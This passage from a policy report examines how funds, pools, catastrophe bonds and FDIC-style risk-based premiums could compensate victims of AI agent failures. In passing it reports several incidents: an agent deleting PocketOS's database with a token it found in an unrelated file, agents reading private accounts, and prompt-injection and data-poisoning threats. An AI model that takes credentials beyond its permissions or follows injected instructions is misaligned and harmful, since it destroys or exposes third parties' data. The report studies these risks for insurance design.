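| None | $2.5 billion | $15 billion |
| One | $3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Two | $3.75 billion | $10 billion |
| Three | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |

One bankruptcy would remove 17 percent of the money in the AI pool, whereas the bankruptcy of a firm with one reactor would remove about 1 percent of the nuclear pool. Alphabet could find $3 billion without much trouble, but a start-up that loses money every year might be unable to, so a competitor's mistake could bankrupt it. Its bankruptcy would raise the bill for the remaining four firms to $3.75 billion each.

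The pool would be in worse trouble if one cause damaged several members at the same time. Trout and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Someone might poison training data that many developers use, or discover a way around safeguards that works on every model. A malicious instruction might spread from agent to agent, or a flaw might turn up in a protocol that nearly all agents use to connect to other software. A court ruling could also increase every developer's liability at once.

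So far, researchers have only demonstrated the technical attacks, and none has caused a major loss. Developers also patch their systems quickly, and each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues add that most firms that build applications keep a backup model from another provider. A backup model helps during an outage, but it cannot restore records that an agent has already deleted.

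Developers could also run out of money at the same time, even if only one had made a mistake. After a disaster large enough to draw on the pool, investors would probably sell shares in every AI company, and firms that depend on new investment would struggle to raise any. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, warns that a collapse in investor confidence could leave AI companies unable to pay for the harm they cause. Something similar happened in Japan, where the other nuclear companies had to start contributing while their own reactors stood idle after the accident. But households there still had to buy electricity and the government backed the arrangement, and AI developers cannot count on either.

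It therefore seems quite possible that a few AI developers would fail together, so retrospective premiums are a risky way to fund an AI pool's largest payments. They would work better if a bank guaranteed each developer's share. Spreading the premiums over time would also help. A developer that owed $3 billion would pay about $470 million a year if it paid at the nuclear pool's pace. The fund would then have to borrow, most likely from a government, to pay victims promptly.

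The developers that could most easily pay into a pool have the least reason to join one. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, and a pool would mainly expose them to the mistakes of weaker firms. Trout would like AI companies to set up a mutual voluntarily. If they don't, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. Membership should probably be compulsory from the start, even though a voluntary mutual may be more cooperative, because a pool without the richest developers would have little money.

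### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond avoids the risk of unpaid premiums because investors put up the money before anything goes wrong. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI.

A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond to investors and keep their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, the investors lose some or all of their money, which pays for the damage. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

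The fee has to be much higher than the expected loss because investors know little about the risk. AI Frontiers assumes that they would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, making the fee 10 to 14 percent. If five developers paid $10 million a year each, their $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million.

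This is about 3 percent of a $15 billion layer. Covering the whole layer with bonds at the same price would cost developers $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion a year, although expected losses would be only $300 million. AI Frontiers expects the market to grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators make cover compulsory and investors gain confidence. But catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

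Investors would also lose their money just as their technology shares were falling, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would presumably pass the cost on to developers.

The definition of a disaster matters at least as much as the price. AI Frontiers compares three:

- A court award of damages is accurate, but victims might wait years for it.
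- A measurable event, such as an agent gaining control of more than a certain amount of computing power, would release the money quickly. However, the event might occur without harming anyone, or an agent might do great harm without setting it off.
- A total for losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

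AI Frontiers suggests that a measurable event could trigger the transfer of a bond's money into a protected account, and a court would decide later whether to release it. This would secure the money but would not speed up payment. A compensation fund could pay victims sooner under its own rules and use the bond to refill its account. The fund should be the bond's beneficiary. If the money went to a developer that had just become insolvent, victims might have to share it with the developer's landlords and lenders.

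### The argument over liability caps

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap a subsidy because it protects owners from part of the cost of the worst accidents. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, the $84 billion above the cap would cost about $840,000 a year to insure, even if the insurer made no profit. With the cap, the owner pays nothing for that risk, and the people who live near the reactor bear it. Supporters reply that the system gives victims a secure source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly.

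*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly and solely liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the cap would not make them careless, because bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. Victims are better off if the cap is well above what the company could pay by itself and insurance covers the difference.

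Whether this is right depends on the company. Suppose that an agent causes $60 billion of damage, and that the law caps liability at $15 billion, which a pool guarantees:

| | Victims receive without the cap and pool | Victims receive with them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with $5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Developer with $100 billion | $60 billion | $15 billion |

The cap doesn't reduce what the first developer's victims receive, since that developer could never have paid more than $5 billion. But the second developer's victims lose $45 billion, which is a subsidy to the developer. Trout's argument requires a cap far above the liable firm's wealth, and $15 billion is much too low for the largest technology companies.

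Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would increase safety spending. Trout expects that developers would instead do less, and society would lose some of the benefits of AI. But if developers can afford an activity only because other people bear the cost of its disasters, it may be right for them to do less of it. That depends on how large the benefits to everyone else are, and nobody has a good estimate of them.

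Each insurance policy can have its own limit, so insurers' inability to cover unlimited losses is not a reason to cap the developer's liability. A pool can also stop paying at $15 billion while the developer remains liable for the rest, much as Japan combined a shared facility with unlimited liability. AI developers have raised enormous sums without a legal limit on losses. The remaining argument for a cap, that investors won't fund a dangerous technology without one, therefore applies less to AI than it did to nuclear power in the 1950s, when it was a serious concern.

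A drawback of making developers exclusively liable is that other firms have less reason to prevent harm. If Anthropic alone had been liable for the deletion at PocketOS, Railway would have had less reason to stop storing backups beside the original data. Trout's proposal covers only catastrophes and near misses, where the developer probably has the most control.

### A government layer above the pool

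*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a system like Price-Anderson's for new uses of AI, including risk management tools in health care and self-driving cars. Henson argues that AI, like early nuclear power, is too unpredictable for ordinary insurers to price. That may be true at first, but most self-driving car accidents are separate and fairly small, and insurers cover such losses well once they have some data. The comparison with reactors therefore fits better where one failure could harm thousands of people at once.

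The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focuses on those larger failures in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which recommends dividing losses into three layers. The responsible firm would bear the first layer, called a private retention, before the pool pays. The industry would fund the second, and the federal government would cover losses above both. CSIS mentions about $500 million for the retention and tens of billions for the industry's pool, but says the order matters more than the amounts. Developers and insurers would lose their own money first, so they would still have a reason to prevent disasters.

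Pooling losses among firms is better than a government program that shares losses from the start. Trout and colleagues describe the US program for terrorism insurance as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. Trout also warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that badly designed backstops create severe moral hazard.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the federal layer now but put it into effect in stages, once a national incident database has shown how large the losses are. It also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the total loss must be, and which official decides. Vague definitions can lead to expensive disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion, until they settled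 in January 2024.

A government that promises to cover rare disasters should charge for that promise, because it has a cost even in years without a disaster and may lead developers to take more risks. CSIS is therefore too optimistic when it argues that the federal layer would never pay out and would cost nothing if AI turns out to be easily insurable.

Copying Price-Anderson exactly would also give victims less than CSIS intends. CSIS describes the federal government as a backstop to the nuclear industry's two layers of coverage, but for large reactors Congress has agreed only to consider paying more. An AI law would have to commit the government to pay a specific amount and identify the source of the money.

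The first layer has paid every US nuclear claim so far, but it barely exists for AI. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies have limits of no more than $50 million, and that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. No known agent incident has caused losses close to $500 million, so a pool that began paying at that level would not have helped Hugging Face or the car-rental firms. They would need a compensation fund that pays small claims from the start, with the pool above it to cover rare disasters.

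In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a way for the government to charge for the top layer. The US government used to charge each nuclear plant a fee equal to its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so owners could not lower the fee by making an existing plant safer. Trout would instead charge AI developers for each large training run, according to how dangerous experts think it is.

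The experts, including the developers, would estimate the chance of particular disasters and predict how the others would answer. They would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most of the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Part of the fees would go to safety research that developers also chose to support.

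This is a clever way to get information from companies without making them reveal their secrets. But six developers could easily agree to give low estimates, so Trout proposes large fines for collusion and a majority of independent experts among those surveyed. The method also rewards people for knowing each other's beliefs rather than for being right about disasters. If nearly all the experts underestimated a danger, they would still be paid for their answers, and the fee would be too low.

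## How deposit insurance charges banks for risk

A fund can charge careful members less only if someone can measure how careful they are. Since 1993, US banks have made risk-based contributions, which rise with the payer's measured risk. The money goes into the Deposit Insurance Fund, run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency. In the third quarter of 2026, the FDIC insured 4,205 banks and savings institutions and had 39 on its list of problem banks, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026).

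### What happens when a bank fails

Deposit insurance is a guarantee fund, so it pays only when the bank cannot. The FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, or more for someone with accounts in several legal categories. When a bank fails, the FDIC either finds another bank to take over the accounts or pays depositors itself, usually within days. It then takes the depositors' place as a creditor and sells the bank's assets.

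Suppose a failed bank owes its depositors $1 billion, of which $800 million is insured, and its loans and buildings sell for $900 million. Insured and uninsured deposits rank equally, so the sale returns 90 cents for each dollar of deposits. The fund pays out $800 million, recovers $720 million from the sale and loses $80 million. The uninsured depositors lose the other $20 million.

Most bank failures cost the deposit insurance fund very little. The FDIC expects to lose $5.5 million on Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, which closed in August 2026 (Sanneh, *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*, 2026). According to an FDIC staff memo, Felton's *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (2025), about three banks failed each year from 2016 to 2022, at an average total cost of $172 million a year, but five failed in 2023 and cost the fund $18.8 billion, excluding losses that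 other banks are repaying separately. The 2023 cost was about 109 times the earlier annual average, so a few quiet years would be a poor basis for deciding how much an AI fund should collect.

### How much the fund should hold

The FDIC's reserve ratio is the fund's balance as a percentage of total insured deposits. At the end of June 2026 the fund held $161.1 billion and the ratio was 1.48 percent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026).

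The law requires the FDIC to set a target of at least 1.35 percent. The agency chose 2 percent every year from 2011 to 2025, and its staff recommended the same for 2026. The fund has never reached that level, and in mid-2026 it was about $57 billion short.

The 2 percent target comes from a study of the fund's income and losses from 1950 to 2010. FDIC staff calculated how large the fund would have had to be before each of two banking crises to stay above zero without higher rates. It would have needed about 2 percent before the crisis of 2008 and more than 2.25 percent before the one in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A repeat of the earlier crisis could exhaust a fund that had only just reached its target, so Felton treats 2 percent as a minimum.

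The main reason to save so much in advance is to avoid raising rates during a crisis, when banks can least afford it and may respond by lending less. The FDIC can also borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury, which gives it cash to pay depositors while it waits to sell a failed bank's assets. The loan does not improve the fund's balance, because the FDIC has to repay it. Felton describes the credit line as suitable for unforeseen losses but not for expected ones.

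The ratio can fall even when hardly any banks fail. During the pandemic in 2020, people put so much money into their accounts that insured deposits grew faster than the fund, and the ratio dropped below 1.35 percent. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) raised every bank's initial rate by 2 basis points (0.02 percentage points) from the start of 2023. The ratio was back above the minimum by mid-2025. An AI fund could fall behind much faster, because the number of agents in use can grow far more quickly than bank deposits.

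### How the FDIC calculates a premium

A bank's yearly premium is its assessment base multiplied by its rate:

premium = (average total assets − average tangible equity) × rate

Tangible equity is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank, excluding intangibles such as goodwill. Subtracting it from the bank's assets leaves roughly what the bank has borrowed, including its deposits. A bank with $11 billion of assets and $1 billion of tangible equity has a base of $10 billion. It pays $5 million a year at a rate of 5 basis points and $30 million at 30 basis points.

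The present schedule, which FDIC (2024) sets out, took effect in January 2023. For banks insured for at least five years, the rates in basis points are:

| | Small banks | Large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate | 5 to 32 | 5 to 32 |
| Discount for unsecured debt | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| Surcharge for brokered deposits | none | up to 10 |
| Final rate | 2.5 to 32 | 2.5 to 42 |

The discount, which cannot exceed half the initial rate, goes to banks that have borrowed from long-term investors who would lose their money before the fund lost any. Brokered deposits, which come through middlemen who look for the highest interest, allow a risky bank to grow quickly.

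When the FDIC sets insurance premiums, it treats banks with less than $10 billion in assets as small. Government examiners visit each small bank, usually every 12 to 18 months, and grade it from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. These grades are called CAMELS ratings, after the initials. The FDIC combines them with figures from the bank's accounts, including its profits, growth and share of bad loans. Since the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016), the weights on these measures have come from a statistical model that estimates each bank's chance of failing within three years.

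The examiners' overall rating then limits the initial rate, which must fall between 5 and 18 basis points for a bank rated 1 or 2, between 8 and 32 for a bank rated 3, and between 18 and 32 for a bank rated 4 or 5. A bank with excellent accounts and a base of $5 billion might pay $2.5 million a year. If examiners rated the same bank 4 because they distrusted its management, it would pay at least $9 million.

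Large banks have a scorecard that also considers how much the fund would lose if the bank failed, as S&P Global explains. One part produces a performance score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more risk. It reflects the examiners' ratings and the bank's ability to survive bad loans or a sudden loss of funding. The other part produces a loss severity factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The FDIC multiplies the two to get a total score, *S*. A bank with a score of 30 or less pays the lowest initial rate and one with 90 or more pays the highest. Between those points, the rate in basis points is:

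rate = 5 + 27 × (1.4245 × (*S*/100)³ − 0.0385)

Suppose two banks each have a base of $10 billion and a performance score of 60. The first would leave small losses if it failed, so its factor is 0.8, its total score is 48 and it pays about $8.2 million. The second has a factor of 1.2 and a total score of 72, and it pays about $18.3 million. The banks seem equally likely to fail, but the second pays more than twice as much because its failure would cost the fund more.

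The FDIC can move a large bank's total score by up to 15 points if it thinks the formula leaves something out. This adjustment and much of the rest of the score depend on what examiners notice. Silicon Valley Bank had a satisfactory overall rating until 2022, the year before it collapsed. In August 2026, the FDIC and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). This could make the ratings better at predicting failure, or it could lead examiners not to raise poor management until it damages the accounts.

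The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (June 2026) would cut initial rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones, and raise the dividing line between them to $30 billion. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that established community banks would pay a total of $1.1 billion a year instead of $1.6 billion. There was no sign of a final rule by early December 2026.

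The proposal would also give large banks a discount of up to 1 basis point for sharing information the FDIC could use to manage and sell them after a failure (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). This would reward a bank for making its failure cheaper, even if failure became no less likely. An AI fund could similarly give a discount to developers that keep good logs, which would make claims cheaper to settle.

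### Flat rates, free cover and a fund below zero

When Congress created the FDIC in 1933, it required the agency to charge every bank the same rate, which began at about 8.3 basis points of deposits. For 60 years, a reckless bank paid the same premium as a cautious one with equal deposits. After bank failures in the 1980s ran down the fund, Congress ordered the FDIC to base premiums on risk.

The system that began in 1993 sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and their supervisors' opinion of them. The safest group paid 23 basis points and the riskiest paid 31, so moving from the riskiest group to the safest cut a bank's premium by only about a quarter. Under today's initial rates, the same move would cut it by 84 percent.

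The fund then recovered and passed its target, which was 1.25 percent at the time, and from 1996 the FDIC charged the safest banks nothing. A law passed that year barred the agency from charging well-run, well-capitalized banks while the fund stayed above the target. More than 90 percent of banks paid nothing for most of the next decade. A very safe bank paid the same as one that was merely good enough, a bank could double its deposits without paying more, and hundreds of new banks joined without contributing.

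Congress ended this in a law signed in 2006, which let the FDIC charge every bank regardless of the fund's size. But the new rates began only in 2007, and many older banks had credits for premiums paid before 1996, so the fund had little chance to grow before the financial crisis. It held about $52 billion at the end of 2007. Two years later its balance was about $21 billion below zero, after the FDIC set aside money for failures it expected. During the crisis, in 2009, the agency imposed a special charge on banks and then made them pay about three years of premiums in advance, roughly $46 billion.

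The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised the minimum target for the fund's reserve ratio from 1.15 to 1.35 percent and removed the target's upper limit. It also changed the assessment base, which had been a bank's domestic deposits. Under the old rule, a bank could lower its premium without becoming any safer by borrowing from investors instead of depositors. The FDIC also decided against paying dividends from a full fund. Its long-term plan instead lowers rates when the reserve ratio passes 2 percent and again when it passes 2.5 percent.

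An AI fund with a fixed target could easily repeat the mistake of 1996 after a few quiet years. Suppose a careful developer pays $12 million a year and a careless one pays $40 million. If the fund is full and stops collecting, neither developer pays anything, so the careless one is no longer charged for its extra risk. If the fund instead takes $10 million off each bill, they pay $2 million and $30 million, and the careful developer still pays $28 million less.

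### The rescue of uninsured depositors in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days later. About nine-tenths of the deposits at each bank were uninsured, largely because companies kept far more than the $250,000 insurance limit in their accounts. Under the ordinary rules, those companies would have had to wait for part of their money and might have lost some of it. The government instead protected every depositor at both banks, using an exception for failures that threaten the wider financial system.

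In the earlier example of a failed bank, such a rescue would raise the fund's loss from $80 million to $100 million. The law requires the FDIC to recover the extra $20 million from the banking industry through a special assessment, as the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* explains. For the two banks that failed in March 2023, the FDIC estimated the extra loss at about $16 billion when it adopted the assessment that November.

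The FDIC charged other banks according to the uninsured deposits they held at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. It collected 3.36 basis points a quarter for seven quarters, then cut the rate to 2.97 for the eighth and last to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits paid on $20 billion of them, or about $53 million over the two years. Thousands of smaller banks paid nothing. If the FDIC has still collected more than the final loss, the banks that paid will get a credit against their ordinary premiums.

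This was a reasonable way to divide the bill, because banks with many uninsured deposits had the most to lose if the panic spread. But the two banks whose customers benefited most had already failed and paid none of it.

The rescue also shows that a legal limit on payments may not hold in a crisis. If an AI fund's limit meant that the 10,000 firms in the earlier faulty-update example recovered only a fifth of their losses, Congress might well decide to pay them in full. Developers would then argue about who should repay the government, unless the law already specified this, as US banking law does.

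### Which parts an AI fund could copy

An AI fund could copy the basic formula, which multiplies a measure of the payer's size by a rate based on its risk, but finding the right rate would be much harder than copying the formula. The fund could also copy the credit line and the practice of saving steadily between disasters.

Banks file detailed accounts every quarter in a standard form, and examiners can visit to check them. AI developers have no standard form for reporting how well they contain their agents, and no public body grades all of them as examiners grade banks. A law could create both the form and the grading body, at some expense. The FDIC, which supervises and insures banks, had operating expenses of $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a fifth of the premiums it earned, according to Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*.

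The FDIC also insures enough banks to learn from their failures. It covered 6,191 institutions at the end of 2015, shortly before it adopted the statistical model, and FDIC (2016) classed 6,080 of them as established small banks. If 1 percent of 6,000 banks fail each year, the agency has 60 new failures to study annually. If each of six AI developers has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, the average wait for the first one is about 17 years. Small incidents would provide data sooner, but they may be a poor guide to large ones. There are far more deployers than developers, so a fund could use statistics to set deployers' contributions for ordinary losses.

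Under the ordinary rules, a bank's failure can cost the fund no more than the bank's insured deposits, an amount the FDIC can find out in advance. Nobody can set a similar limit for a coding agent, because a customer who pays $20 a month for one might use it to destroy $3 million worth of a stranger's records. An AI fund could limit each victim to $250,000, as the FDIC limits each depositor, but it would not know how many victims to expect, so it could not set its target as a percentage of insured losses. It would have to decide how large a disaster it should be able to pay for and save toward that, without the 60 years of records that FDIC staff used.

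Regulators can also close a failing bank, and they generally have to act soon after its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets. At that point the bank may still own enough to repay most of what it owes. Regulators could not spot a dangerous AI developer from its accounts in the same way, because a company can have plenty of money while its agents are breaking into other people's servers. Closing the company also would not stop copies of its open-weight models from running. The power to make a developer suspend a test or withdraw a model would be more useful, but only if someone noticed the danger in time.

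Even the threat of expulsion would be weaker for a compensation fund. The FDIC can end a bank's insurance, and few people would leave their savings in an uninsured bank. A developer's customers have much less reason to care whether a fund compensates strangers harmed by the developer's agents. For expulsion to matter, the law would have to make membership a condition of selling or running agents.

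Deposit insurance's promise to pay also prevents some losses, because depositors who know that their money is safe have no reason to join a run on their bank. Erdélyi and Erdélyi, who modeled their AI guarantee schemes partly on financial ones, point out that the financial schemes help maintain trust in the financial system. Trust in an AI fund might help developers find customers, but it would not make an agent less likely to delete a third party's database.

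## What an AI developer's contribution could be based on

Before an AI fund could use a formula like the FDIC's, it would have to decide what to count. Each of the obvious candidates has a weakness that some firms could exploit:

| Basis | What it measures | How a firm could game it | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales, including those unrelated to agents | Give the agent away with other software | Open-weight developers, and start-ups with few sales |
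| Computing power | Roughly how capable a model is | Train a small model on a large one's output | Firms that adapt someone else's model |
| Agent actions | How much agents do | Pack many steps into one command | Agents that act rarely but drastically |
| Permissions | How much damage an agent could do | Declare narrow permissions but leave passwords within reach | Firms whose agents only read or advise |
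| Safety tests | How often and how badly an agent fails in trials | Train for the test, or submit a safer version than the one on sale | Firms that can afford to repeat tests |
| Audit standards | Whether a firm has certain safeguards and procedures | Choose a lenient auditor | Large firms with compliance staff |
| Past claims | Harm that victims have reported | Pay victims privately, or start a new company | New firms and lucky ones |

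### Revenue, computing power and agent actions

Revenue is an easy basis for contributions because companies already report it to tax authorities. But suppose one developer earns $1 billion a year from a chatbot and another earns the same from coding agents that can change live systems. A 0.1 percent levy would charge each $1 million, even though their products may pose different risks. Trout and colleagues call revenue a crude proxy and would rather measure how much AI a company uses, for example by counting the requests it sends to a model. They want model providers to send these figures to insurers automatically.

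A contribution based on sales or customers' usage would not have covered OpenAI's July test, because no customers were using the agents in it. A fund should therefore also count what agents do in a developer's own tests.

A fund that charges developers per action also has to define an action. An agent can delete 10,000 records in 10,000 steps or with one command. Charging by the token, the small chunk of text developers usually use to measure usage, avoids that problem but charges developers more when their agents check their work. A better unit is an action that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as a payment, a message or a deletion.

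A charge on the computing power used to train a model would reach developers who give their models away. However, the developer would pay only once, however many people used the model. Computing power also predicts what a model can do better than it predicts the ordinary damage the model will cause, since a fairly weak model can wipe a database. This basis seems more suitable for the catastrophe layer, for which Trout proposes a fee on training runs.

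### Permissions, safety tests and audits

A model that is harmless in a test environment can cause ruinous losses in a bank. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) simulates insurance for a range of customers and compares a single price per product with prices that reflect the customer, the task and the agent's actions. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The simulation uses invented customers and rules for calculating losses, so the amounts mean little, but a flat price would probably have the same kind of effect in reality.

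Their risk score depends most on whether an action is irreversible. On 5,000 records of coding agents, the score distinguished failed runs from successful ones only moderately well. Given one of each, it would identify the failure about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That may be good enough to sort agents into a few broad classes, but it is too weak to set individual prices.

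The score also treats actions that only read data as unable to cause a claim. That would be wrong for a fund that pays for privacy losses, because reading alone can cause them. In two of the accounts they entered, OpenAI's agents only read the contents.

A fund could base a simple scale of contributions on the "rule of two," a security guideline that Trout and colleagues describe. Under this guideline, an agent should have at most two of three powers: handling input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a stranger's hidden instructions on a web page and follow them by sending that stranger a company's customer list. The fund could charge a much higher rate for such agents.

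An agent can do more than its formal permissions suggest. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, used a token it had found in an unrelated file. A safety test could check for this behavior by leaving a token where the agent will find it.

Trout and colleagues recommend two main kinds of test. Performance evaluations estimate how often an agent fails in normal work. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent misbehave to estimate how bad a failure could be. Neither is much help with very rare failures. An agent that takes a harmful step in 3 of every 10,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing 10,000 trial tasks without one, yet it would take about 300 harmful steps in every million real tasks.

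To make cheating harder, the fund could buy access to the agent as an ordinary customer and keep the test tasks secret. It would also have to repeat the tests, because developers update their models often.

Audits can cover things that tests of a model cannot, such as whether anyone responds to alerts at night. But an audit that checked only whether OpenAI had a monitoring tool would have missed the problem in June, when the tool worked but the staff on call let the test continue.

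Auditor quality is another problem. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 firms selling AI assurance services in the United Kingdom, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation body. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to check AI companies' claims about their safeguards. The fund should also choose which licensed organization audits each developer, because a developer that picks its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

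### Why a clean record says little

Experience rating sets a contribution by the payer's own past claims. It fails for rare disasters because most risky firms, like safe ones, have no past claims.

Suppose that a developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster each year. Its chance of going ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. A developer with a tenth of that risk has about a 99 percent chance. If half of all developers are of each type, a firm with ten disaster-free years still has a 48 percent chance of being the riskier type, compared with 50 percent before considering its record. A fund that set contributions in proportion to risk would therefore cut the firm's contribution by less than 4 percent for its record.

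A disaster is much more informative. After one, the firm would have a 91 percent chance of being the riskier type, and the fund should raise the firm's contribution by about two-thirds. But by then the fund would have paid for the disaster, and the firm might be bankrupt.

In practice the claims record is even less useful, because nobody has ten years of experience with agents like today's. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold in a year. Claims against a developer from three years ago would probably involve products it no longer sells.

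Experience rating works better for small, frequent losses. A large deployer whose agents normally cause 40 minor claims a year will almost never have a year with only 10, so a fund could reasonably charge it more than a similar firm that averages 10.

A charge based on claims gives developers a reason to hide incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have traced to them. The fund should not raise a developer's rate merely for reporting such an incident, and it should heavily penalize concealing one.

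### What the loss data contain

A fund could base its first rates on industry-wide losses if good data on them existed. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear. Data on deepfakes and copyright suits are of little use for estimating how often agents delete third parties' records.

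Lawsuits are a particularly poor basis for setting contributions because they would give too much weight to intellectual property and too little to safety failures. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions about AI with incidents in a public database. Intellectual property accounts for 29 percent of the opinions, but the nearest category of incident accounts for only 0.2 percent of the database. Safety problems and failures of AI systems make up 26 percent of the incidents and have no clear counterpart in the opinions.

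Incident counts vary widely between sources. In July 2026, the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports, listed about 16,379 incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges duplicate records from the OECD's monitor and two other databases, treats an episode and any later lawsuits over it as one incident, and analyzes 1,901 incidents. If a fund estimated the average loss by dividing the same total by each count, the paper's count would give an average more than eight times larger than the OECD's.

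The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). That paper considers underreporting so widespread that a database's count is probably a minimum for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents wrongly. The AI Incident Database now separates out some relevant cases, with a group in its May to July roundup for AI systems that act on accounts, money or infrastructure (AI Incident Database, 2026).

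The most serious gap is the cost of each incident, which public databases rarely if ever record. Reuters (2025) reports median damages of $4 million in settled AI lawsuits, citing Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. The typical loss is probably far lower, since few people with small losses sue.

A fund also needs to compare incident counts with usage. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents involving the leading AI models roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years. A fund that counted only incidents might have concluded that each use of AI was becoming more dangerous. Trout and colleagues warn, however, that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of harm, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

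CSIS recommends a federal incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on aviation's safety reporting system. It considers this the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on, because insurers need to know how often losses occur and how large they are. A compensation fund would also produce some of this information, because every claimant would have to document a loss in dollars. A fund with a few thousand claims might soon have better data than any existing database.

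Claims would still provide little information about disasters that have not happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest estimating the cost of those disasters by copying an exercise from the US terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires most insurers in the program to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centers in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. An AI version could help estimate how much money a fund needs, but not how likely the disaster is or which developer is most likely to cause it.

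### How insurers price agents now

Insurers do not appear to publish their rates for covering AI agents, and the available policies are fairly new. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists an October 2024 addition to Axa XL's cyber policies, AI cover for Google Cloud customers from May 2025, and a small-business policy that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched in March 2026.

Insurers still assess much of this risk by hand. They ask about a customer's revenue, industry and safeguards, and whether its agents carry out decisions or only recommend them. According to CSIS, underwriters at Beazley require companies to answer questions about how they govern their AI. Munich Re covers the performance of one mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. There does not seem to be one audit that all insurers require.

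Trout and colleagues propose something more systematic. A full audit would come first, followed by technical tests about every quarter and another full audit each year. Customers would have time to fix any problems before the insurer raised the price or refused to renew. The price itself would come from this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

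Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three terms adjust for the agent's design, the industry it works in, and the risk that one fault will cause many claims at once.

Suppose an agent performs 100 million actions a year and causes 2 incidents per 100 million actions, each doing $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the three adjustments are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.3, and the insurer wants a 10 percent profit, the premium is about $260,000. But the adjustments are largely guesswork, and if each is 30 percent too high, the premium is more than twice what it should be.

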